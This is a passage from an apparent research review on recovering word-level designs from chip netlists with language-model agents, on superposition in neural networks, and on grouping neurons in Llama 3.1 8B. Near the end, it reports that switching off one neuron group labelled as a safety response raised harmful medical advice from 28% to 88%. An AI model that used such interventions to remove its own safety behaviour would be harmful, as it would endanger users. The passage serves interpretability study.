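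A separate language-model agent rewrites each cone as compact design code without seeing the rest of the netlist. A formal checker either proves that the new code matches the cone or returns an input for which they differ. After a failure, the agent can try twice more. If it still fails, the original gates stay. Other agents then combine the rewritten pieces and remove duplicated logic, and the checker has to approve every change.

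So a wrong rewrite cannot get into the final code. An unhelpful one can, as the 4-bit counter shows. With shared gates, its netlist needs six Boolean operators:

```
r0 <= NOT r0
r1 <= r0 XOR r1
g  =  r0 AND r1
r2 <= g XOR r2
h  =  g AND r2
r3 <= h XOR r3
```

Here are three answers that would all pass the proof, with their compression R, the share of the netlist's Boolean operators that an answer eliminates:

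| Answer | Boolean operators | R |
|---|---|---|
| The six lines above, copied | 6 | 0% |
| A separate formula for each bit | 7 | −17% |
| `r <= r + 1` | 0 | 100% |

The separate formulas do worse than the copy because they compute `r0 AND r1` twice. Only the last answer treats the four bits as a number. Efe and colleagues set their 60% recovery threshold before the main runs and did not tell the models about it.

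### Five ways to cut a netlist

Smaller tasks are easier for a language model, so LOCA might work only because its pieces are small. To test this, Efe and colleagues cut two circuits, b05 (890 gates) and b11 (1,235 gates), in several ways and gave the pieces to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Method | What goes into a piece | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced partition | Gates chosen so that few wires cross between pieces of similar size | Close to a gate-level copy |
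| Unbalanced partition | The same, but sizes may differ more | 0 of 6 runs, R at most 30% |
| Community detection | Gates with many connections to one another | 0 of 6 runs, R at most 30% |
| Register cuts | The next-value logic of each flip-flop, without grouping related bits | R of 33–49% (b05 only) |
| Grouped cones | The complete next-value logic of a group of related flip-flops | 5 of 6 runs on b05, 3 of 3 on b11 |

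The balanced pieces were about as large as the cones, and the model received a similar number of checks on them, so size and feedback cannot explain the difference. Efe and colleagues think grouped cones work because they keep the complete next-value logic of related bits together.

The counter suggests how this happens. If a partition cuts the wire g, one piece must produce g because the other needs it, and the checker will reject any rewrite that leaves it out. Neither agent can write `r + 1` because neither has the whole addition. With register cuts, each agent has everything that determines its own bit but can't see that the other bits follow the same pattern. An agent with the grouped cone can replace all six lines at once.

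This is the most direct evidence in either project that good groups of flip-flops make a circuit easier to describe, but it comes from one model and two circuits. None of the five methods built complete cones around randomly chosen flip-flops, which would have shown how much the result depends on choosing related ones. The experiment also processed the cones one after another, which avoids duplicated logic. LOCA normally processes them in parallel, and that version, with the same model, recovered b05 in only one of three runs and b11 in none.

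### Successes and failures

The main comparison covers 21 pairings of a language model with a circuit. LOCA recovered the circuit at least once in 17 pairings, while giving the model the whole netlist in one prompt worked in six. LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs (74%), and the standard whole-netlist prompt succeeded in 7 of 152 replies (5%).

These rates exaggerate the benefit of cutting up the netlist, because a LOCA run calls a model many times and a reply takes only one call. Efe and colleagues therefore gave the cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the whole netlist, the same checker and a budget equal to the cost of a typical LOCA run. It succeeded in 3 of 21 sessions on seven circuits, while LOCA with the same model succeeded in 62 of 70 runs on those circuits.

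The difference was smaller on five circuits that the team had not used while developing LOCA:

| Model | LOCA runs | Whole-netlist replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20 of 25 | 20 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 of 15 | 36 of 50 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 | 34 of 50 |

Some of Haiku's whole-netlist successes depended on register structure that was easy to spot. It recovered one of these circuits, an audio interface, in all ten replies. When the researchers changed how the registers encoded their values, without changing what the circuit did, Haiku recovered it in only one of ten. LOCA recovered the altered circuit in all five runs.

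LOCA still produced proven code in the four pairs where it failed, but the code was not compact enough. On b10, a controller with only 111 gates, the best R was 27% with Haiku and 26% with Sonnet, although GPT-6.1-sol recovered it every time. Sonnet reached 45% on b11 and 39% on a DES encryption circuit with 3,375 gates. For b10 and b11, Efe and colleagues blame duplicated logic that the clean-up missed. An earlier version of LOCA with a different clean-up step recovered b11 in all four runs, so the problem there was probably in reassembling the pieces, not in the grouping.

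### What compression can and cannot detect

Compression can detect a gate-by-gate copy, but it can't confirm that the recovered words are the designer's. If two 8-bit registers load under the same condition, code could treat them as two 8-bit words, one 16-bit word, or two 8-bit words that each mix bits from both registers. None of these versions needs Boolean operators, so all three have an R of 100%. If one of the real registers later fed an adder, the mixed version would have to extract that register's bits and rejoin them, but R does not count those operations.

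The cost measure in *RTLREX* does count them, so it would penalise a scrambled word wherever the circuit used it as a number. Even so, *RTLREX* does not rely on cost alone. The researchers also read the recovered code to see whether it describes operations on words. Their system produced exactly equivalent code for all 100 circuits in one test set, but only 80 passed this check. The other 20 were bit-level formulas.

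One answer in the *RTLREX* comparison group was exact and shorter than the *RTLREX* answer (57 against 61 on the paper's measure), but it still failed the reading. The same language model produced it without the special recovery tools, for a circuit that computes a function of 16-bit floating-point numbers. The code performed the general calculation and then corrected the result for one particular input and its negative. An engineer who read it would find most of the calculation, plus an exception that the designer probably never intended.

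Efe and colleagues found another weakness when they gave the gates false labels, so that an attacker had to guess what each type of gate computed. Sonnet produced compact code from some wrong guesses too. The proof shows only that the code matches the gates as the attacker interpreted them.

They also tested directly whether compact code is easier to understand. They took 42 equivalent versions of one small circuit, ranging from the netlist to the designer's code, and asked Haiku 19 questions about how the circuit behaves. Haiku answered 44% correctly when R was below 20%, and 82–87% when R was 40% or more. It scored 79% on the designer's code. On two other circuits, Haiku made a small requested change correctly in 10 of 10 attempts starting from recovered code and in 7 of 10 starting from the netlist.

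So compression does seem to go with understanding, at least up to a point. But the questions covered a single circuit, and accuracy had already levelled off well below the 60% threshold. A language model, rather than a person, answered the questions, whereas the Maggie team's expert had to explain what a recovered algorithm was for. According to Karadağ and colleagues, researchers have barely studied how to explain an algorithm's purpose, and the only methods so far rely on experts working by hand.

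### Clean netlists and missing data

Karadağ and colleagues also warn that many methods depend on unrealistically clean test circuits. Almost all assume an error-free netlist, although reconstructing a netlist from photographs of a chip regularly introduces errors. Some researchers test on circuits that synthesis has not optimised, or that contain only arithmetic.

LOCA's test netlists were optimised, but Efe and colleagues had proved each one equivalent to its source code. Every design also had a single clock and a known reset state. If a netlist were faulty, LOCA would treat the faults as part of the design and preserve them in its proven code. Maggie was a more realistic test because its netlist had gaps. The team still depended on simulation, which is sensitive to netlist errors, and on signals recorded from a working phone. An analyst with only photographs of a chip might have neither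 a sound netlist nor a working device.

Results in this field are hard for outsiders to check. Only 18 of the 187 papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed had working tools and results that could be tested. The Maggie study is one of the seven whose main results they reproduced, though several people worked on both the study and the review. The Maggie team did not publish the phone chip's netlist, by agreement with Apple and the chip's manufacturer. Other researchers can run the published tools on open designs, but they would have to extract the netlist again to repeat the analysis of Maggie.

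## A small network with more features than neurons

DANA and most of the other hardware programs put each flip-flop in exactly one register. Putting each neuron in exactly one feature must fail under superposition, when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. Others had already suspected this, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier clear demonstration in a neural network.

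The toy models are very small networks, trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose. One of them compresses the values of five features into two numbers, then has to reconstruct all five values from them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, one in each number. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five.

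The network computes

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of feature values, h holds the two stored numbers and y is the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it. The constants b are adjustable, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and y.

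### Three colours in two neurons

A version with three features is small enough to work out by hand. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use red, green and blue, and store them in directions 120 degrees apart:

```
red    ( 1.0,  0.00)
green  (-0.5,  0.87)
blue   (-0.5, -0.87)
```

(The 0.87 is half the square root of 3.) No nonlinear function acts on the two stored numbers, so they are not strictly neurons, but the name is convenient and the grouping problem is the same.

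To read a colour, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that colour's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. A direction multiplied by itself in this way gives 1, and any two different directions give −0.5. If the strengths of the colours are r, g and b, and the constants are zero, the readouts before the ReLU are

```
red    r - 0.5g - 0.5b
green  g - 0.5r - 0.5b
blue   b - 0.5r - 0.5g
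```

The terms with −0.5 are interference, the effect of one feature on the readout of another. Here are four inputs:

| Input (r, g, b) | Stored numbers | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

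With one active colour, the ReLU removes all the interference and the output is exact. With two equally strong colours, the network outputs the right colours at half strength. When a weak green is active alongside a strong red, the green disappears from the output.

In the second and third rows, a better decoder would recover the right answer from the stored numbers, because we can solve for the colours' strengths if we know that at most two are active. In the last row, the three colours cancel, so no decoder can tell white from black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same stored numbers.

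### Why rare features can share

Two features can share a neuron with little error if they are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error for two features and one neuron. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network can store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so that the sign shows which is active. The two cancel out when both are active, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². If the network instead stores only the first feature and always reads the second as 0, the error is p. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with one feature dropped, but sharing gives the larger error when p is above 0.5.

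Larger layers also have more room. If d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

or more. For three directions in two dimensions this is 0.5, so the colours are already as far apart as they can be. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is only 0.03. Small overlaps can still add up, because twenty active features that each contribute 0.03 to the same readout change it by 0.6.

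### Why no partition can work

A partition puts every neuron in exactly one group and has no empty groups, so n neurons can form at most n groups. If a layer of n neurons has more than n features, at least one feature has no group of its own. The colour network's two neurons can be partitioned in only two ways, into one group or into two, and neither gives each of the three colours its own group.

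The proof holds however a program compares neurons, so a better similarity measure would not help. It assumes the layer has more than n features. A partition can also fail when a layer has enough neurons for its features, as in the earlier two-neuron layer, where French and code each used both neurons.

Overlapping groups avoid the limit, since ten neurons have 1,023 non-empty subsets. But they can't distinguish green from blue, which each use both neurons and differ only in the sign of the second. The answer therefore has to include weights as well as membership.

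Searching for directions instead of partitions makes the set of possible answers much larger. Four bits have 15 partitions and ten have 115,975, but directions vary continuously, so no finite list contains them all. Even if we round angles to whole degrees, there are 7.7 million ways to choose three different directions for two neurons.

That doesn't prove that directions are harder to find. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to partition 32 flip-flops, too many to try one by one, whereas a program can improve a direction gradually because a small turn changes the error only slightly. The difference is clearer in how we judge an answer. A flip-flop is either in the right register or not, but a direction can be off by two degrees, which a score such as NMI can't measure.

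Using larger built-in components as the units does not solve the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, also respond to multiple unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. A small set of neurons may still explain what a model does on one task.

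### Rotating a layer

The colour network has another property that no netlist has. We can turn all three directions by 30 degrees:

```
red    ( 0.87,  0.5)
green  (-0.87,  0.5)
blue   ( 0.00, -1.0)
```

The angles between the directions are the same as before, so every readout in the table is unchanged. Originally the second neuron did not respond to red, and now the first neuron does not respond to blue, but we can't learn anything about what the network computes from either fact.

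In general, if one layer computes h = Wx and the next computes Vh, we can multiply W by any invertible matrix M and V by its inverse:

(V M⁻¹)(M W)x = VWx

The network has different weights and activations but computes the same function. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has no privileged basis, meaning its axes are no more special than any other directions. Their examples include the residual stream of a transformer, the usual design for language models. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

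A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately makes the choice of axes matter. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so we can't rotate this layer without changing the function. We can still reorder its neurons, or multiply one by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Elhage and colleagues normally reserve the word "neuron" for layers of this kind. They expect features to align with such neurons more often, but not always.

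Rotation also shows why mixed neurons are weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that each have their own neuron and rotate the layer by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, although the layer still has no more features than neurons and the features' directions are still at right angles.

### What a netlist fixes, with two exceptions

An engineer can rename the wires of a netlist, list them in another order, or invert a wire and add an inverter wherever a gate reads it. These changes are similar to reordering and rescaling ReLU neurons. Afterward, every wire still carries the same bit or its inverse, never a weighted sum such as 0.87 of one bit plus 0.5 of another. The gates determine which wires exist, so an analyst looking for the bits of a word has a finite list of candidates.

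But the designer's bits may not all be on that list. Suppose the code contains

```
x = a XOR b
y = x XOR b
```

Since y always equals a, synthesis can connect y directly to a. If nothing else uses x, synthesis then removes both gates, leaving no wire that carries the signal the designer named x, so no grouping of wires can recover it.

The other exception looks more like superposition. A controller may have three flags, A, B and C, of which at most one is on. Synthesis can store them in two flip-flops:

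| Flag that is on | q1 | q0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Three flags now share two storage cells, so no partition can give each flag its own cell. As with the colours, this works because the flags are not on together, and the cells have no code for A and B at once. But the controller never turns on two flags at once, so the circuit can always recover A exactly as `q0 AND NOT q1`. Features in a network are at best rarely active together, and the readout is wrong when they are. An engineer would also usually treat q1 and q0 as one 2-bit word that holds the controller's state. A partition can find that word, and the flags are its possible values.

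If the three flags were independent, they would have eight combinations, but two flip-flops have only four states. So hardware can share storage cells in this way only when the design rules out some combinations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A method for finding features in superposition has to return more directions than there are neurons. Principal component analysis, which REPCA applied to netlists, returns at most one per neuron. The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the network they want to understand. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it computes

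z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is a recorded list of activations and z is a longer list. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction, with length 1. The reconstruction ĥ is thus a weighted sum of directions plus a constant c. In the basic version, training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents so that most are zero for any one input. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ. The penalty is necessary because, with enough latents, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations perfectly. Some later versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the few largest latents.

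The colour network shows that this objective doesn't always favour the true features. Suppose that each colour is either 0 or 1 and that at most two are on. Apart from black, there are six possible inputs, and their stored numbers lie on a circle at intervals of 60 degrees: red, red with green, green, green with blue, blue, and blue with red. Now take an SAE with six latents, whose directions d_i point to these six places, and let

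z_i = ReLU(2 d_i·h − 1)

For each input, the matching latent has the value 1. Its two neighbours get 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the rest are negative before the ReLU. The reconstruction is exact, and the penalty is λ for every input. An SAE with latents for only the three true colours would need two active latents for every mixture, giving a penalty of 2λ. The objective is therefore lower for the SAE in which half the latents stand for pairs of features. Shi and colleagues describe the same incentive in SAEs for language models.

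The researcher also chooses the number of latents, much as REPCA's user had to guess the number of words. An SAE can merge features, as here, or spread one feature over several latents (feature splitting), so the number of latents doesn't tell us how many features a model has. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. They also report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore isn't enough to show that the directions are right.

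### Do language models store features this way?

Without a list of a language model's features, nobody can directly check whether they outnumber its neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. It notes that SAEs can find interpretable features even in networks without superposition, so their success does not establish that language models use it.

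Neurons that respond to unrelated things are common in language models, and shared spelling is a possible explanation alongside superposition and rotation. A neuron may be active for both a river bank and a bank that lends money because it responds to the written word "bank", before the model has distinguished the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates the effects of shared spelling and shared meaning, and attributes most of the overlap to spelling, with only a small remainder that looks like real superposition.

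Better evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review. Individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly. We would expect this if features share neurons, though Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

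In a model's output layer, we can count the directions, because each token (a word or piece of a word) has one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that Llama 3 8B calculates scores for more than 128,000 tokens from only 4,096 numbers. The tokens' directions therefore have to overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the output layers of four model families and found that the average squared overlap was roughly 1/m in a layer of width m. Their toy model predicts that the part of a model's error that depends on width also falls as 1/m. In the real models, it fell as 1/m to the power 0.91, close to the prediction.

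Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in strong superposition. This holds for the output layer if each token counts as a feature, but they did not measure the intermediate layers, where interpretability researchers most want to find features. The overlaps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m too.

Language models may not use superposition the way the 2022 toy models do, if they use it at all. In those models, interference is mostly harmful, and the ReLU has to remove it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that when features tend to occur together, as they often do in language, a network can arrange related features so that they reinforce one another. A small network trained on such data produced clusters of related words and circular arrangements like those found in real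 language models.

### Computing with shared neurons

A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) says that a layer computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. Computing features this way takes more neurons than storing them. The number of dimensions needed to store rarely active features can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs between pairs of inputs, and finds that the number of neurons must grow roughly as the square root of the list's length. For a million ANDs, that is about 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

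Such results show what is possible, but not what training produces. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others, which seemed to show computation in superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. A connection that bypassed the neurons had changed the task from ReLU(x) to

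ReLU(x) + Mx

where M mixes the inputs with one another. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the connection and trained the network to reduce the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well with fourth powers, whereas with squared errors it again learned only half of them. Higher powers favour spreading the error across outputs. If a network gets half its outputs exactly right and has an error of 1 on the others, switching to an equal error on every output lowers the total squared error only if each error is below 0.71, while the limit for the fourth power is 0.84.

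In the new network, each input activates a group of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 groups. To test whether these groups identify the inputs, the researchers took the activation values that one input produced and placed them on another input's neurons. The strongest output was always the second input's. They also rebuilt the network from the list of groups and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a group, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, while the solution that ignores half the inputs had a loss about 28 times as high.

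Overlapping groups of neurons describe this network almost completely, with hardly any need for individual weights, although no partition of the neurons can describe it. This is closer to recovering words from a hardware circuit than the colour example would suggest. But this is one small network with a task and a loss chosen for the purpose, and its outputs are systematically too low.

Shared neurons also make connections harder to interpret. In the colour network, the combined weight from red to green is −0.5 only because their directions overlap. The network's task doesn't relate the two colours. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one example.

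Direct tests of computation in superposition in language models have only just begun. In theory, a network that computes this way has to suppress small amounts of interference while preserving real features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two features' directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models. They averaged the differences in activations between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", to get candidate feature directions. They pushed the activations in an early layer along two of these directions at once and measured how far they had to push before a late layer changed by a set amount.

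They fitted the results with

(s₁/t₁)ᵖ + (s₂/t₂)ᵖ = 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions, and t₁ and t₂ are the pushes needed along each direction alone. If p is 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, only the total size of the push matters. A larger p means that the model resists mixtures more than single directions. The prompt-based directions gave a p of about 2.3, and directions from an SAE gave a smaller value that was still above 2. Random directions and principal components gave about 2.

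The pattern fits the theory and appeared in all six models, but the effect is small. With p at 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction does alone. The test also can't confirm that the candidate directions are the model's own features.

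## Grouping the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by inputs and effects

One might still be able to describe how a language model does a particular task if the task involves few neurons, even if no partition of the model's neurons can recover all of its features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, were enough to account for a simple grammatical task.

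### A test with singular and plural verbs

In this task, the model reads the start of a sentence and has to continue with a verb that agrees with the subject, such as "are" after "The parents" or "is" after "The parent". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of the test's four kinds of sentence, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

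The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a set of neurons, which they call a circuit, the researchers fix all the other neurons at their average activations and measure m again. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_model comes from the intact model and m_none from the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If these are 5 and 1, and the circuit gives 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also do the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the others free. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the same formula then gives 0.

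With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect. Circuits of sparse autoencoder latents needed about as many units. Most earlier work had used such trained dictionaries because researchers believed neurons were too hard to interpret.

### Why earlier neuron circuits were larger

Arora and colleagues made two changes. First, they used the activations inside each MLP (multilayer perceptron) as neurons, whereas earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs. The MLP in each layer of Llama expands the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream into 14,336 activations, and a table of weights called the down-projection then mixes these back into 4,096 outputs. Circuits made from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the outputs. The same gap appeared in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google.

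The researchers attribute this to the activations having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. This is plausible because the down-projection can spread one neuron's value over thousands of outputs. A circuit that depends on the neuron would then have to include many of those outputs.

The second change was the method for ranking neurons. Switching off every neuron in turn would take too many runs, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance, or attribution, from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with the neuron's activation. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between a neuron's activations on two paired sentences. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

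The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which multiplies each activation by its gradient in a simplified model. Llama's nonlinear function multiplies x by a factor σ(x) that depends on x, and RelP treats this factor as a constant. Llama also multiplies pairs of signals, and activation times gradient would count each product twice. If the signals are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but each signal is assigned 6, for a total of 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at these multiplications. It needs one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients used ten. The simplification affects only the choice of neurons, because the researchers test every circuit on the original model.

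A circuit with few neurons can still be complex. When the researchers also removed connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) gives another reason to take neurons seriously. A transcoder is a trained dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that predicts an MLP's outputs from its inputs. Piotrowski searched 13 public transcoders for latents whose weights closely match those of one neuron. In late layers, over half of all latent activations came from such latents. The other latents varied more between training runs. So these dictionaries partly recover the neurons, though a recovered neuron may still respond to several unrelated things.

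### Twenty-three neurons sorted by hand

Arora and colleagues then studied a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons that mattered for the answer, Austin. They read automatically written descriptions of these neurons, picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Interpretability researchers call such a group a supernode because it appears as a single node in a diagram of the computation.

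The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant, which they call steering. Steering could change the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model named the capital of another state. Steering a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

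The six groups match those that other researchers had found in a different model by using a trained dictionary. That is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues knew those categories when they chose the neurons, and they left 234 of the 257 unsorted. They said the field needed a principled way to cluster neurons.

### Profiles of inputs and effects

A second paper by the same team, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the sorting. Its method describes each neuron in a circuit by two lists of numbers, which together make up its attribution profile. The input list shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output list shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the model's five highest logits. For a neuron with activation a, the entries are

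input i: x_i · ∂a/∂x_i

output j: a · ∂y_j/∂a

where x_i represents the i-th token at the model's input and y_j is the j-th logit.

Researchers more often describe a neuron by the text around the places where it is most active and by the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues found that these descriptions miss a lot. The eight preceding tokens could explain a neuron's activation well only in Llama's first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

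Here are invented profiles for two neurons in the Dallas question, shortened to two tokens and two logits:

| | From "state" | From "Dallas" | To "Austin" | To "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

ADAG treats the lists as vectors and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. We multiply the lists entry by entry, add the results and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. This gives 4 / (2 × 2.24), or about 0.9, for the inputs and 0.05 / (1.005 × 0.5), or about 0.1, for the outputs. The two neurons respond to nearly the same words but have different effects.

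ADAG combines the two similarities by their harmonic mean:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

The plain average would be 0.5, the same as for two neurons that are moderately similar on both sides. ADAG also replaces negative similarities with 0 before it takes the mean, so if two neurons respond to the same words but one raises the logit of "Austin" and the other lowers it, their combined similarity is 0. The researchers wanted to put such neurons in separate groups because their effects would partly cancel if someone steered them together.

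The program repeats the calculation for every prompt in a set and averages the results over the prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. Two neurons that never occur in the same circuit get a similarity of 0. A pair that occurs together only once, with a similarity of 0.9, scores as high as a pair that averages 0.9 over fifty prompts, although one prompt is much weaker evidence than fifty.

### From similarities to labelled groups

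These similarities form a network in which similar neurons have strong links. ADAG divides it by spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal table with the total strength of each neuron's links, the program computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that L only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) In a network of k separate pieces, these eigenvectors would reveal the pieces exactly. In a real network the pieces are connected and the eigenvectors give an approximate division. Each neuron gets k coordinates, one from each eigenvector, and a standard method called k-means groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. The result is a partition of the neurons, and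 the user chooses k.

Language models then write the labels. One model receives the average profile of a group and proposes a description. Another receives only the description and the prompts, and predicts the profile. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and real values, keeps the best candidate for each side, and has a third model summarise the two in a few words.

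### State capitals

The researchers ran ADAG on a set of questions about state capitals and measured the quality of the groups in three ways. One is the silhouette score, which for each neuron is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that a neuron is about as close to another group as to its own. The other measures are the variation in group size (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the share of pairs within groups whose effects on the output are entirely opposed. The table gives the results for 64 groups.

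| Method | Silhouette | Variation in size | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| ADAG with the plain average | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| ADAG without dividing by D | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| Plain average, without dividing by D | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means directly on the profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

ADAG's silhouette score is low, at 0.19, and was only 0.07 with 16 groups. The neurons do not fall into clearly separate clusters, so the boundaries between groups are partly a product of the method. The version with the highest silhouette produced groups of very uneven size, so the researchers did not choose by that score alone. The harmonic mean, the most distinctive part of the method, made only a small difference at 64 groups, and dividing by D mattered much more. The harmonic mean helped more at 16 groups, where the plain average had a silhouette of −0.10.

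The labels did better. The researchers compared the automatic descriptions with an expert's for eight groups they had made by hand for the Dallas question. On the input side, the average correlations were 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. On the output side, they were 0.81 and 0.65. The language model had an advantage because it could submit the best of 20 attempts, as judged by the same model that did the scoring. Some labels also seem unstable. One group appears as "western state capitals" in one table of the paper's appendix and as "Montana capitals" in another.

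In the steering test, the researchers switched off the groups one at a time. The intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead, and switching off this group had a similar effect on questions about California and Georgia. Without the group "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 53% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22%. These effects fit the labels well. But none of the other 23 groups tested on this question changed the probability of "Austin" by more than ten percentage points. In the question about Los Angeles, switching off the group "Los Angeles California" still left "Sacramento" at 89%.

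The researchers also applied ADAG to variations of a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice. The model did so in 28% of its answers to the basic prompt. Switching off a group of 13 neurons, whose label described a safety response, raised the rate to 88%. Another group had a similar label, "medication safety deflection", but switching it off reduced the rate to zero, although the label suggests the rate would rise.

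### ADAG and LADA

In hardware analysis, the LADA program by Xu and Pagliarini uses a rule close to ADAG's. To propose merging two groups of flip-flops, it measures how similar their predecessors are and how similar their successors are, then takes the smaller value. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, LADA's rule gives 0.1 and ADAG's gives 0.18.

The two rules never differ by more than a factor of two. If a is the smaller similarity and b the larger, the harmonic mean is

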